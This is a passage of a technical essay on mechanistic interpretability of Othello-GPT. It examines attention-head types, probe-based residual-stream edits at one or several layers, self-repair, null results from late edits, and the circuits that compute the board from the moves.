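| 6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The researchers argue that the heads in blocks 1 to 4 are all "mine" or "theirs" heads, which gather what the network needs to work out the board. Last-token heads first appear in block 5. The researchers infer that the board is largely final by then, and that later blocks pass the result to the last positions, where last-token heads pick it up. This would also explain why edits fail in the deeper blocks. They are unsure what first-token heads do, but suggest that attending to the first token may be how a head behaves when it is inactive.

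Contrary to this description, the first four blocks don't contain only "mine" and "theirs" heads. Three of the eight heads in block 1 and two in block 2 belong to none of the four types. The text also cites a head in block 6 as an example of a first-token head, though the census shows practically none there.

The census shows the large change between blocks 6 and 7, not at block 5. Seven of the eight heads in both block 5 and block 6 are "mine" or "theirs" heads, the kinds that supposedly build the board. This agrees better with the probes, whose accuracy levels off after block 6. The case for block 5 rests on a single last-token head, and attention patterns are weak evidence because they show which positions a head reads from but not what it takes from them. A head that attends only to the latest move reads from its own position, so it doesn't bring in anything from elsewhere in the game.

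### Other single-layer edits

Nanda had edited single layers a few months earlier, with a simpler method. Let $d$ be the direction that separates "mine" from "yours" for one square, scaled to length 1. The projection $x \cdot d$ then measures how strongly the stream $x$ represents the disc as the current player's. Nanda reversed its sign and multiplied it by a scale $\lambda$:

$$x' = x - (1 + \lambda)(x \cdot d)\,d$$

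With $\lambda = 1$, the edit reverses the sign of the projection and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The first attempt, after block 5 with $\lambda = 1$, worked well. Nanda tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 16, and later cases needed tuning, partly because the edit multiplies the existing projection, so reversing one close to zero does little. Editing after block 4 worked better in one case. Flipping two discs at once worked less well and less reliably.

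Even the successful edits were incomplete, since newly legal moves tended to get lower logits than moves that had been legal all along. Nanda notes that raising a move's log probability from −11 to −4 would still be a large effect. The move would become about 1,100 times more likely, though a normal legal move at −2 would still be about seven times more likely than that. Nanda's list of possible reasons includes a probe trained on a later block, a computation spread over several blocks, and redundancy from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. Nanda calls the edits the weakest part of the work because they are a few case studies and not a systematic test. They show that a single-layer edit can succeed at around blocks 4 and 5, but they provide little evidence about how blocks compare.

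Baldwin (2024) ran a larger test in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, using a new eight-block network trained on 5 million games. About 28,000 times, Baldwin took a pair of unrelated games and replaced the stream in one with a vector encoding the board from the other. Baldwin computed this vector with the pseudo-inverse of the probe, a matrix that gives the shortest vector with the desired scores, so the edit erased everything the probe doesn't read. Baldwin then measured the probability that the network gave to moves that were illegal on the new board, which is easier to interpret than cosine similarity.

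Baldwin's edits worked best at blocks 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at block 6. After edits in early blocks, the represented board mostly reverted to the real one, probably because attention in later blocks brought back information from the real moves. Late edits also failed. In Hazineh and colleagues' experiment, the network's original prediction survived late edits, whereas Baldwin's method erased the information about legal moves that the network had already computed, and the remaining blocks could not recompute it. Both results suggest that by the late blocks the prediction depends on more than the board represented in the residual stream.

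Baldwin also found a weakness in edits that change one square at a time. Flipping A1 from white to black also flipped the probe's reading of B2, because the directions for the two squares overlap. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the intended board but not on the one it now represented. The method that Hazineh and colleagues used avoids this problem by setting the scores of all 64 squares.

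The best block for an edit depends on what the edit changes. When Baldwin made an edit after block 1 to change whose turn it was, the network rebuilt most of the board with the colours exchanged. The same edit still worked reasonably well after block 3. *MetaOthello* reports a similar result for networks trained on two sets of rules at once. In one pair, the second game is normal Othello except that a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. On move sequences that are legal in both games, the researchers pushed the stream towards the second game, one block at a time. Only a push at block 5 clearly increased moves that fit the second game, and it hardly changed the board that the probe decoded. In another pair, where the second game removes flanked discs instead of flipping them, the push worked at blocks 2 and 3 and had essentially no effect at block 5. The researchers conclude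 that the network commits to one set of rules early when the games are this different.

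## Why do other experiments edit several layers at once?

Hazineh and colleagues found that a single edit in the middle blocks can shift Othello-GPT's logits towards those for another board. But their measure can improve while the network still gets some of the legal moves wrong. The main experiments that check the full list of legal moves repeat the edit at several blocks. This casts some doubt on the claim that the board is complete by mid-depth. If the later blocks only read the board, one edit should be enough, because whatever it adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later block cancels it.

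### Five edits in a row

Li and colleagues changed one square at a time, using their two-layer probe for black, white and empty. They edited only the stream at the last position, but they did so at a starting block and again after every later block:

1. Run the network on a game and stop after the starting block.
2. Adjust the stream by gradient descent, as in the single-block edits, until the probe for that block decodes the target board.
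3. Run the next block on the edited stream.
4. Edit the result in the same way, and continue until block 8.

They repeated the edit at several blocks because they thought editing only one was unlikely to work, since attention in later blocks can still retrieve information about the real game from earlier positions.

They tested the method on 1,000 boards that legal play can produce and 1,000 that it cannot. If the target board had $N$ legal moves, they took the network's $N$ highest-rated moves and counted the illegal moves on this list plus the legal moves missing from it. Suppose black opens with C5 and the edit turns D5 back to white. White then has five legal replies: B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. Without the edit, the network's top five would be C4, C6, E6 and two squares that it rates as illegal. If those two are also illegal on the target board, the list contains three illegal moves and lacks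 three legal ones, for a total of six errors.

Editing worked best when it started after block 4, which meant five edits. The average number of errors per case fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. Every illegal move on the list replaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the reachable boards had no errors, and for unreachable boards the figure is at least 97%. No legal game contains the unreachable boards, so memorised positions can't explain the success on them.

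Li and colleagues also explain why the starting block matters. The first blocks don't yet represent the board reliably, so edits there do damage. If the edits start near the end, the probe decodes the new board, but too few blocks remain to compute the new legal moves. Starting after block 4 works even though the first four blocks processed the real board, so the last four could still revise anything the earlier blocks had computed about legal moves.

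### The disc that flips back

While making these edits, Li and colleagues decoded the board after each block. In the example they show, the first edit, after block 5, turns the disc on C4 from white to black, but after block 6 the probe decodes a white disc again. When they repeat the edit there and after the later blocks, the disc stays black.

Perhaps the repetition matters, because the first edit leaves something in the stream that makes later blocks restore the disc less strongly. Or block 6 may just be the last block that writes much about the board, in which case a single edit after it would also have held. Probe accuracy rises until block 6 and then levels off, which fits this simpler explanation. One could test this by editing only after block 6 and decoding the board after blocks 7 and 8.

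A block can also undo an edit without responding to it. Let $p$ be the projection of the stream onto the direction for the disc's colour, positive for white and negative for black. Suppose an edit changes $p$ from 3 to −1. If block 6 then adds 2, as it would have without the edit, $p$ becomes 1 and the stream represents the disc as white again. If the edit had set $p$ to −3, adding 2 would have given −1, and the disc would have stayed black. So whether an edit lasts depends on its strength as well as its depth.

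### Several edits or one strong edit

Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single vector addition at each block:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. To give the current player one of the opponent's discs, they set $d$ to the linear probe's direction for "mine" on that disc's square. To erase a disc, they use the direction for "empty". Making this addition at every block works at least as well as the more complicated method.

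| Edit | Errors without edit | Errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient descent, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, changing a disc's owner (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, erasing a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

In an appendix, they vary which blocks they edit and report that the predictions change only if they edit enough blocks. This is hard to interpret, because more edits also make a larger total change. If no block cancels the additions, editing five blocks leaves $5\alpha d$ in the stream. A single addition of $5\alpha d$ might work just as well, and comparing the two would show whether the number of edited blocks matters apart from the total size of the change.

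Baldwin provides some evidence that editing after a single block can be enough. Baldwin added probe directions only after block 4. In one example, an edit to two discs removed the probability of the moves that had become illegal and made the newly legal moves as likely as the others, which Baldwin calls near-perfect. Turning an empty square into a disc also worked almost perfectly, although in normal play a square never fills unless someone plays there. But these are individual examples with tuned edit strengths. Baldwin gives no average error to compare with the 0.10 of Nanda and colleagues, and the network is a different one.

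Baldwin did need several blocks to edit a different property, the corner of the board that players favour. Baldwin trained a network on games in which players chose the legal move they most preferred 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy, but a similar probe reached 93% on the network trained on unbiased games, so the layout of the discs mostly reveals the corner. After an edit at one block, the predictions reverted to the original ones. Edits at several blocks could change the top move, but the old preference never disappeared completely. Stronger edits made all moves about equally likely, whether legal or not.

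The corner edit also disturbed the model's representation of the board, which recovered over the next few blocks. So one strong edit can't always replace several weaker ones. When the direction for one property overlaps with the directions for others, an edit strong enough to last may also damage the representations of those other properties.

### Where the old board comes from

If later blocks restore a disc's old colour, they must get it from somewhere the edit did not reach. They may get it from the streams at earlier positions, as Li and colleagues assumed. Most heads in blocks 5 and 6 attend to earlier moves, so many heads could carry the colour forward.

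The other possible source is the edited stream itself. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may still use information that earlier layers wrote there. A block receives only the sum of all contributions so far, so it can't separate out what any single block added. If an edit reverses this sum along the direction for a disc's colour, the old colour can survive only in other directions. Singh and colleagues found no second linear copy of the board after block 6, but intermediate results could remain, such as which discs the latest move flipped.

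Nanda and colleagues found a direction for this property, "flipped". Subtracting it for a disc that had just flipped, without adding "mine" or "yours", reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The network may therefore use this trace when it chooses a move. However, a disc that has just flipped always belongs to the opponent, so the direction for "flipped" may overlap with the one for "yours". The edit may therefore have worked partly by directly changing the network's representation of the board.

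Baldwin's whole-board edits help to separate the two sources because they left no trace of the real game in the stream at the last position. When the board reverted after early edits, the information must have come from earlier positions. After an edit at block 4, the decoded board became noisier but stayed close to the new one. So in that network, attention to earlier positions restores much of the board in the early blocks and much less from block 5 onward. If the same is true of the network that Li and colleagues used, the flip at block 6 more likely comes from a weak edit or from traces at the same position.

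Editing all positions after a single block could test the role of earlier positions more directly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think such a method could have a strong effect, but say that someone still has to invent it. It is hard to decide what to write at the earlier positions. Copying all the streams from another game would succeed trivially, because the remaining blocks would compute exactly what they compute in that game. Changing only the board directions would be more informative, but each earlier position represents an earlier board, so the experimenter would have to decide what colour the disc should have had after every move.

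### Self-repair and dropout

Nanda and colleagues also consider self-repair, in which later components change their output to compensate for a change in an earlier one. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a certain person plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's original top answer.

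Replacing the output of an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in that logit.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of self-repair to the normalisation step before the unembedding. This step rescales the stream to a standard size, so if one contribution becomes smaller, the others count for more. It happens after the last block and affects only the logits, so it can't explain why a disc changes back after block 6.

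McGrath and colleagues measure the effect on a logit and leave open whether networks also repair features, such as the colour of a disc. One could test this in Othello-GPT by comparing what block 6 writes along the direction for C4 with and without the edit. Self-repair would require this contribution to change. If it stays the same, the block is writing what it normally writes, which happens to undo the edit, as in the numerical example above.

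Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, describe an effect closer to the disc that flips back, and it occurs in ordinary runs. In five of the seven language model families they examined, many layers partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averages about −0.2. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes wrote part of it back, mostly early in the network. Layers cancel some directions almost completely and strengthen others.

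A small calculation shows what this would mean for edits. Suppose that each block responds to a change $\Delta$ in the stream by adding $\lambda\Delta$, where a negative $\lambda$ means that it cancels part of the change. After $k$ blocks, what remains is

$$(1+\lambda)^k \Delta$$

With $\lambda = -0.5$, an edit $\Delta$ made after block 4 shrinks to one sixteenth of its size by the end of block 8. Repeating the edit after every block leaves a total of almost $2\Delta$ at the end. Strong edits may have a further advantage, because Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction starts to weaken when a layer's contribution is more than twice its normal size.

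But Othello-GPT may not work this way. The pattern is missing in the GPT-2 and Phi families, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason. This makes sense, since a layer that subtracts something dropout has just removed would introduce an error. Othello-GPT follows the design of GPT-2, and Li and colleagues trained it with dropout too.

Researchers have also suspected the opposite, that dropout causes self-repair, because a network that loses random parts of its activations during training benefits from keeping backups. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied shows self-repair without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout could still have made Othello-GPT more redundant. Training Othello-GPT without dropout and repeating the edits at one block and at several would show how much dropout matters.

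### The residual stream as scratch paper

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg can explain the repeated edits without self-repair. They picture the residual stream as scratch paper, where an edit at one layer changes only one version of a board that later layers continue to write. They treat the five edits as separate interventions, one at each depth. They think the better results from editing several layers support the evidence from probes that the board is present at every depth, with varying accuracy.

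Repeating the edit is useful because later blocks keep writing to the board. If no block wrote to it after block 5, a single edit at that point would reach every later block that reads the board.

The scratch-paper account differs from that of Hazineh and colleagues even if both fit the same probe results. A flat accuracy curve shows that the decoded board has stopped improving, but the blocks may still be writing to it. A block that writes the same board again leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the rewriting is noticeable only when someone edits the board and the old one returns. If the board is final at some depth, meaning that no later block writes to it, a disc that someone flips after that depth should stay flipped. On the scratch-paper account, the disc could flip back at any depth, and earlier blocks should already be using the unfinished board to work out moves.

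The C4 example is evidence that the board is not final after block 5, but it could still be final after block 6. Li and colleagues published 100 such cases with their paper. In each case they repeat the edit after every block, so these cases can't show whether a single edit after block 6 would have persisted.

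## Does a late edit without effect show that the board has already been used?

Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board after either of the last two blocks does not change the predicted move, and inferred that the network had already completed the board and read it. The result alone supports neither conclusion. An edit has no effect whenever nothing after it turns the edited directions into logits. This may be because earlier blocks have already read the board, but there are other possible causes. Even if earlier blocks did read the board, they may have done so before it was complete.

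### What an edit can change

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector $d$ to the residual stream at the last position after block $n$. Let $B_k(x)$ be everything that block $k$ adds to this stream, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding. Leaving out normalisation, the logits of a normal run are

$$\ell = W_U x^{(8)} = W_U x^{(n)} + \sum_{k=n+1}^{8} W_U B_k\left(x^{(k-1)}\right)$$

In the edited run, the stream after block $n$ is $x^{(n)} + d$, and every later stream $x^{(k)}$ becomes some $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$. The streams at earlier positions stay the same, because no position can read from a later one. Subtracting the normal run from the edited one gives the change in the logits:

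$$\Delta \ell = W_U d + \sum_{k=n+1}^{8} W_U \left[ B_k\left(\tilde{x}^{(k-1)}\right) - B_k\left(x^{(k-1)}\right) \right]$$

The edit stays in the stream until the end, so it has a direct effect, $W_U d$. The sum is the indirect effect, which comes from later blocks writing something different in response to the edit.

No blocks follow block 8, so an edit $d$ made there changes the logits only by $W_U d$. The unembedding maps 512 dimensions to 60 logits, so at least 452 dimensions of the stream don't affect the logits. The probe's board directions span at most 128 dimensions, two for each square, so they could all lie within those 452. A probe could then read the board perfectly after block 8, even though no edit along its directions would change the logits.

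Because the unembedding is linear, Chiu and colleagues expected a board that the network uses to be linear too. But the unembedding only needs the legal moves in linear form. The colour of a single disc helps little, because the unembedding can't check combinations of squares. Whether a square is empty helps more, because a move to an occupied square is never legal. Multiplying $W_U$ by the probe's directions would show how much of the board the unembedding reads, without any edits.

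In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use the term behavioural null-space for changes that don't affect a computation's output. Information in such a space can still be perfectly readable, as *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* shows in language models trained to play tic-tac-toe. Probes at every layer perfectly separated boards that can occur in a game from boards that can't, but the models responded to both kinds in the same way, with ordinary legal moves.

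### A toy network

A network with two blocks and two numbers in its stream is enough to reproduce the pattern that Hazineh and colleagues found. Let $b$ stand for the board and $m$ for the legal moves, both 0 at the start. Block A adds 1 to $b$. Block B reads $b$ and adds $3b$ to $m$. The unembedding reads only $m$, so the logit is 3. Now set $b$ to −1 at different points:

| Edit | Final $b$ | Final $m$ | Logit |
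|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Before block A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between A and B | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| After block B | −1 | 3 | 3 |

The edit has its largest effect between blocks A and B. A's own contribution cancels an edit made before A, and an edit made after B comes too late because $m$ already exists. Any pipeline that writes a variable and then reads it will produce such a peak. If several idle blocks stood between A and B, the peak would become a plateau that starts after the last block that writes $b$ and ends at the last block that reads it.

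So the depth at which edits stop working is some evidence of where the variable is last read, but very little evidence of when it was finished. Suppose a third block, C, comes after B and adds 0.5 to $b$ as a correction. A probe for $b$ would then be most accurate after C, and edits would have the same effects on the logit as before, even though $b$ was not final when block B read it. Othello-GPT could work like this, since its board still improves in block 6 and other blocks may have used it by then.

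Several blocks may also read the board in turn. If three blocks that each add $b$ to $m$ replace block B, the logit is still 3 without an edit. Setting $b$ to −1 before all three blocks changes the logit by −6. The change is −4 if the edit comes after the first block, −2 after the second, and 0 after the third. With more such blocks, the last would account for only a small part of the total change. The small changes that Chiu and colleagues saw after late edits are consistent with a last block that still reads the board a little.

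### The one-block network

In the one-block network, the edited vector goes straight to the unembedding, so the failed edits measured only $W_U d$. They don't support Hazineh and colleagues' conclusion that shallow networks choose moves without using the board.

Edits after the last block also failed in the four-block and eight-block networks, although edits at earlier blocks show that both networks use the board. It is therefore still unclear whether the one-block network uses its board.

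The fairer test is an edit between the attention step and the MLP. It could start with empty squares, because a probe can already identify them almost perfectly at that point in block 1 of the full network. If the same is true in the one-block network, an experimenter could make an occupied square look empty at that point and check whether the MLP raises the logit of a move to that square.

### Other reasons for a null after block 7

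Only block 8 can still respond to an edit made after block 7 of the full network. The simplest explanation for why such an edit has no effect, which Hazineh and colleagues give, is that block 8 no longer reads the board. Apart from self-repair, at least four other explanations are possible, and each requires a different control.

**The edit may be too small.** Each block adds to the residual stream, so the stream usually grows with depth. Because each block also rescales its input to a standard size, an edit of fixed size makes up a smaller share of what later blocks use. When Baldwin edited whose turn it was, doubling the probe's direction worked best after block 1, while later blocks needed larger multiples. Baldwin instead attributes this to the network having already worked out much of the board for the original player. To test whether size is the reason, one can increase the edit in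 steps and compare it with the normal difference between the two boards along the same directions. If an edit as large as that difference still does nothing, size is not the reason.

**Block 8 may read the board along directions other than the probe's.** Baldwin applied the probe from block 6 to other blocks. It matched the early blocks' own probes but was clearly less accurate after blocks 7 and 8, and Baldwin wonders whether the representation changes as the network computes the final moves. Hazineh and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training a separate probe for each block. But a probe finds directions that predict the board, and the next block may use different ones.

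Distributed alignment search could look for the directions that affect the output. It learns a change of coordinates in which swapping a few coordinates between two runs gives the output that should follow from swapping one variable, such as the colour of D5. After block 7, it might instead find the directions for the legal moves, since swapping those would also give the right output. The formula for $\Delta\ell$ helps distinguish these cases, because swapping finished moves would work mainly through the direct effect, $W_U d$, while swapping a board that block 8 reads would work through the change in what block 8 writes.

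**Block 8 may take its information from other positions.** The edit leaves the earlier positions unchanged, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that information from them can leak into later layers. In the census by Hazineh and colleagues, about two of the eight heads in block 8 still attend to moves by the player who has just moved. To test this, one could save what block 8's attention adds in a normal run on the target board and insert it into the edited run. If the prediction then follows the target board, and inserting the same attention output without the board edit doesn't have this effect, then block 8 does read the board, and information from the unedited positions had masked the edit's effect.

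**The edited stream may be unlike anything the network produces.** Grant and colleagues show how easily this happens. If the normal activations for some class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, then $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both normal. Taking one coordinate from each can give $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They also tested three common kinds of intervention in real language models, and all three moved activations away from their normal distribution. This can be harmless if the change lies in the behavioural null-space, but it can also activate pathways the model never uses in normal operation.

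This problem is especially likely with late board edits. In the toy network, an edit after block B leaves $b = -1$ and $m = 3$, a combination that never occurs in a normal run because $m$ is always $3b$. After block 7 of Othello-GPT, the stream probably holds a board and most of the legal moves for that board. An edit there combines one game's board with another game's moves, and how block 8 handles this mismatch may be weak evidence of what it normally does.

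A standard check measures how far an edited activation $a$ lies from normal ones, using their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, flags activations with $D$ above 2. For Othello-GPT, the threshold should be set from ordinary positions, because even a typical activation in 512 dimensions has a $D$ of about 23. The library then classes a flagged activation as harmless if it changes the output by less than a tenth of the original difference. This rule helps filter out spurious effects, but it can't explain a null result, because it would class every failed edit as harmless.

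A more direct test would compare three edits after block 7: changing only the board, changing only the legal moves, and changing both so that they match. If earlier blocks have finished reading the board, changing the moves alone should work as well as changing both. If block 8 still reads the board, changing both should work better. Hazineh and colleagues made only the board edit. Success with the moves alone would be positive evidence for their account, which a failed edit can't provide.

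### Rotating the whole stream

*MetaOthello* reports an experiment where late edits do work. One of its networks learned both normal Othello and Iago, a game with the same rules but scrambled tokens, so the token for C5 in Othello stands for a different square in Iago. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no higher than for random directions. After the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for rotated random directions.

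The researchers then estimated a single rotation of the 512-dimensional stream from paired activations, pooling all blocks and positions. They gave the network normal Othello games, rotated the stream after one block, and checked whether it predicted the corresponding moves in Iago's tokens. Their score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)}$$

where $P$ is the correct distribution over moves, $Q$ the network's prediction and $U$ a uniform guess. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far a prediction is from the correct distribution, so a perfect prediction scores 1 and a uniform guess 0. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, because the network confidently predicted moves in the wrong tokens. Rotating after any one of blocks 1 to 7 brought it close to 1. After block 8, the score was high for the first prediction and fell as the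 game went on.

The researchers explain this by the position of the edit. With an edit after any of blocks 1 to 7, the remaining blocks continue the computation in Iago's coding. After block 8, only the unembedding follows, so the rotation just relabels the output. Relabelling is almost enough at the start of a game, but later in the game the stream contains more structure that the network computed in the original coding.

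This can't be the whole explanation. If the rotation turned the final stream for an Othello game exactly into the one for the matching Iago game, the unembedding would give the right logits, however long the game. The score can fall only if the rotation fits the final stream poorly in directions that the unembedding reads. The researchers also suggest this, noting that later layers seem more specialised and that the rotation is a compromise between all depths. Errors introduced after block 8 go straight into the logits, while block 8 can still reduce those introduced after block 7.

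The success after block 7 matters more for interpreting the null result in Othello-GPT. A change to the residual stream at that depth can completely change the predicted moves, at least in this network. But the rotation changes both the represented board and any moves already computed, so it doesn't show which of them block 8 uses. The paper's own board edits don't show this either, because they add the probe's directions at all eight blocks. The researchers leave tests of single blocks for later work.

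### Where information is and where edits work

Inferring from failed edits that the board is finished assumes that the best place to edit information is where the network holds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using facts in GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. They used 652 facts that the model could output correctly, such as which country Paris is in.

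They located facts with causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model could no longer complete the sentence correctly, then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. To edit a fact, they changed the weights of one MLP so that the model would give a false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where it found the fact.

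Edits were not more successful at layers where tracing showed a stronger effect. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at layer 6 changed those facts too. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute.

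Most of the variance behind the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, because edits succeeded more than 96% of the time in every other layer, leaving little variation there for tracing to predict. (Other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, gave the same overall result.) Edits fail in the last layer because they act mainly at the subject, which usually comes before the end of the prompt, and no attention remains after that layer to carry the change to the position where the model predicts the answer. As in the one-block Othello network, the location of the edit explains the failure, so we can't infer from the failure where the model stores the fact.

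Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task that were closer to causal tracing. The best match came from training the model to give the correct answer even when the subject was noisy, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance. They conclude that identifying which activations carry a fact during a run, as tracing does, is different from finding where an edit can change the answer.

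Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that even a clear difference between locations can come from the quality of the edit. They edited 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to make it more truthful. When they simply added the average difference between true and false answers, the 16 heads selected by probes did far better than random heads. When they instead used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both came close to training the full model. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these were about as effective as training the full model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

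In Othello-GPT, a poor edit can make a late block look unimportant, so a fair comparison needs the best board edit at each depth. But an unrestricted edit after block 7 could succeed by writing the new legal moves directly. Researchers would therefore have to limit their search to edits that change the model's board representation, then test those edits on positions not used in the search.

Choosing where to edit can still be useful. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared training restricted to selected locations with ordinary fine-tuning in five families of models that act as agents, and concluded that localised editing has real but limited benefits. In the Qwen model, the restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It did slightly worse on the main measure, how much human correction the agent still needed (0.225 against 0.205), but did less damage to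 behaviour that was already correct.

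## Which parts of the model build the board, and which turn it into moves?

Edits to the residual stream reveal little about what any single block does, so researchers have traced the board back to the attention heads and neurons that write it, and the predicted moves back to those that read it. Nanda proposed treating these as two separate problems. Earlier studies of circuits, which are groups of heads and neurons that perform a task together, had mostly followed a task from the input tokens to the logits. In Othello-GPT, the probe's directions locate the board representation between the two, so researchers can study the circuits that compute the board from the moves separately from those that use the board to compute the logits. Nanda calls these modular circuits.

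The method works because the stream is a sum. Let $a^{(k)}$ and $u^{(k)}$ be what the attention and the MLP of block $k$ add to it, and let $d$ be one of the probe's directions. Then

$$x^{(n)} \cdot d = x^{(0)} \cdot d + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( a^{(k)} \cdot d + u^{(k)} \cdot d \right)$$

so every component makes its own measurable contribution to the board that the probe decodes. Comparing $d$ with a neuron's input weights shows, in turn, which squares the neuron reads.

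### Finding the empty squares

Apart from the four central squares, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there, so the network can identify empty squares just by collecting the earlier moves. One attention step is enough for this, which is why the probe's accuracy on empty squares rises from 76.8% to 98.9% in the attention step of block 1.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this from the weights. Let $E_m$ be the embedding of move $m$, and let $V_h$ and $O_h$ be the matrices with which head $h$ extracts information and writes it to the current stream. Whenever the head attends to move $m$, it adds a multiple of

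$$p_h(m) = E_m V_h O_h$$

If this vector marks the square as occupied, it should point away from the probe's direction for "empty". Across the 60 playable squares, the cosine similarity between the two averaged −0.862. So the network represents "empty" largely as the absence of a move.

The model doesn't need attention to find the square of the latest move, because that move's token is already at the current position. In 2024, a project on the heuristics in Othello-GPT found that the embedding marks this square as occupied, with help from a neuron in block 1's MLP. There seems to be one such neuron per square. One head in block 1 adds the square played one move earlier, and another adds the square played two moves earlier. The project's members suspected that other heads cover the older moves, but they didn't check.

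### Carrying colours forward

Colours are harder, because a disc can flip many times. In block 1, Nanda and colleagues found two heads that attend only to one player's moves and three that attend only to the other's. (The census by Hazineh and colleagues also has five such heads in block 1 of their own network.)

The mine/yours coding makes this split useful. Suppose a disc has the value $+1$ when it belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ when it belongs to the opponent. If nobody passes and the disc doesn't flip, its value changes sign from one position to the next. A head multiplies everything it reads by the same matrices, so it can't keep the sign for some positions and reverse it for others. If it attended equally to both players' moves, their contributions would tend to cancel. A head that attends to only one player's moves can use matrices that always keep the sign, or always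 reverse it.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, traced an example of this in a smaller network with 6 blocks, 128 dimensions and 1.2 million parameters. They used dictionary learning, which approximates an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set:

$$x \approx \sum_i w_i d_i, \quad \text{with most } w_i = 0$$

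They learned a dictionary for the output of every attention layer and MLP. They could then trace a feature back through the weights to the earlier features that activated it.

In one example, white plays D3 on move 6, black plays C4 on move 7, and white plays B5 on move 8, which flips C4. At position 8, attention in block 3 activates a feature that describes six squares around these moves. Information about the white disc on D3 comes from position 6, and information about three black discs comes from position 7. The new color of C4 comes from position 8 itself, where block 2 has already computed the flip. One head reads from positions 6 and 8, which are both white's moves, and another reads from position 7, black's move, where the labels are reversed.

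This shows how the network can use earlier boards even though it has too few blocks to update one board move by move. Position 8 uses whatever the first two blocks have worked out at position 7, even if the board there is unfinished. Some of this information is therefore incomplete or out of date. He and colleagues suggest that newer flips usually outweigh outdated colours, and that the network may output a wrong move when they don't, but they leave this for future work.

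The three largest contributions in this example account for only a small share of the feature's activation, and most of the others come from features with the same or a similar meaning. This redundancy can't be due to dropout, since He and colleagues trained the model without it. They don't claim that the circuit works the same way in other positions.

*Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model* (Maar, 2025) describes a previous-colour circuit, which retrieves a disc's earlier colour. If the network has that colour, it only needs to work out which discs have flipped since. *othello gpt 1* (2025) examines a similar idea on a 6 × 6 board, that the network may compute the current board from the previous board and the squares just captured. The work began with a hunch that the network computes the board from additional hidden features, which earlier work had mostly missed because it focused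 on the last part of the computation.

### Working out the latest flips

The network represents which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well a linear probe finds them. This score combines the share of flipped discs that the probe finds with the share of discs it marks as flipped that actually flipped. Accuracy would be misleading because most squares don't flip on any given move. The F1 score rises from 74.8% in the first column of their results to 97.1% in the sixth, then falls slightly. If the columns start after block 1, as they seem to for the mine/yours probe, the probe detects flips best after block 6, where the accuracy for the board also levels off.

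Subtracting the "flipped" direction changes the predicted moves, but this result is hard to interpret because the direction may overlap with the one for "yours". In his own work, Maar removed the overlap by making the "flipped" direction orthogonal to "yours". Repeating the edit with the orthogonal direction would show whether the network uses the flip information itself.

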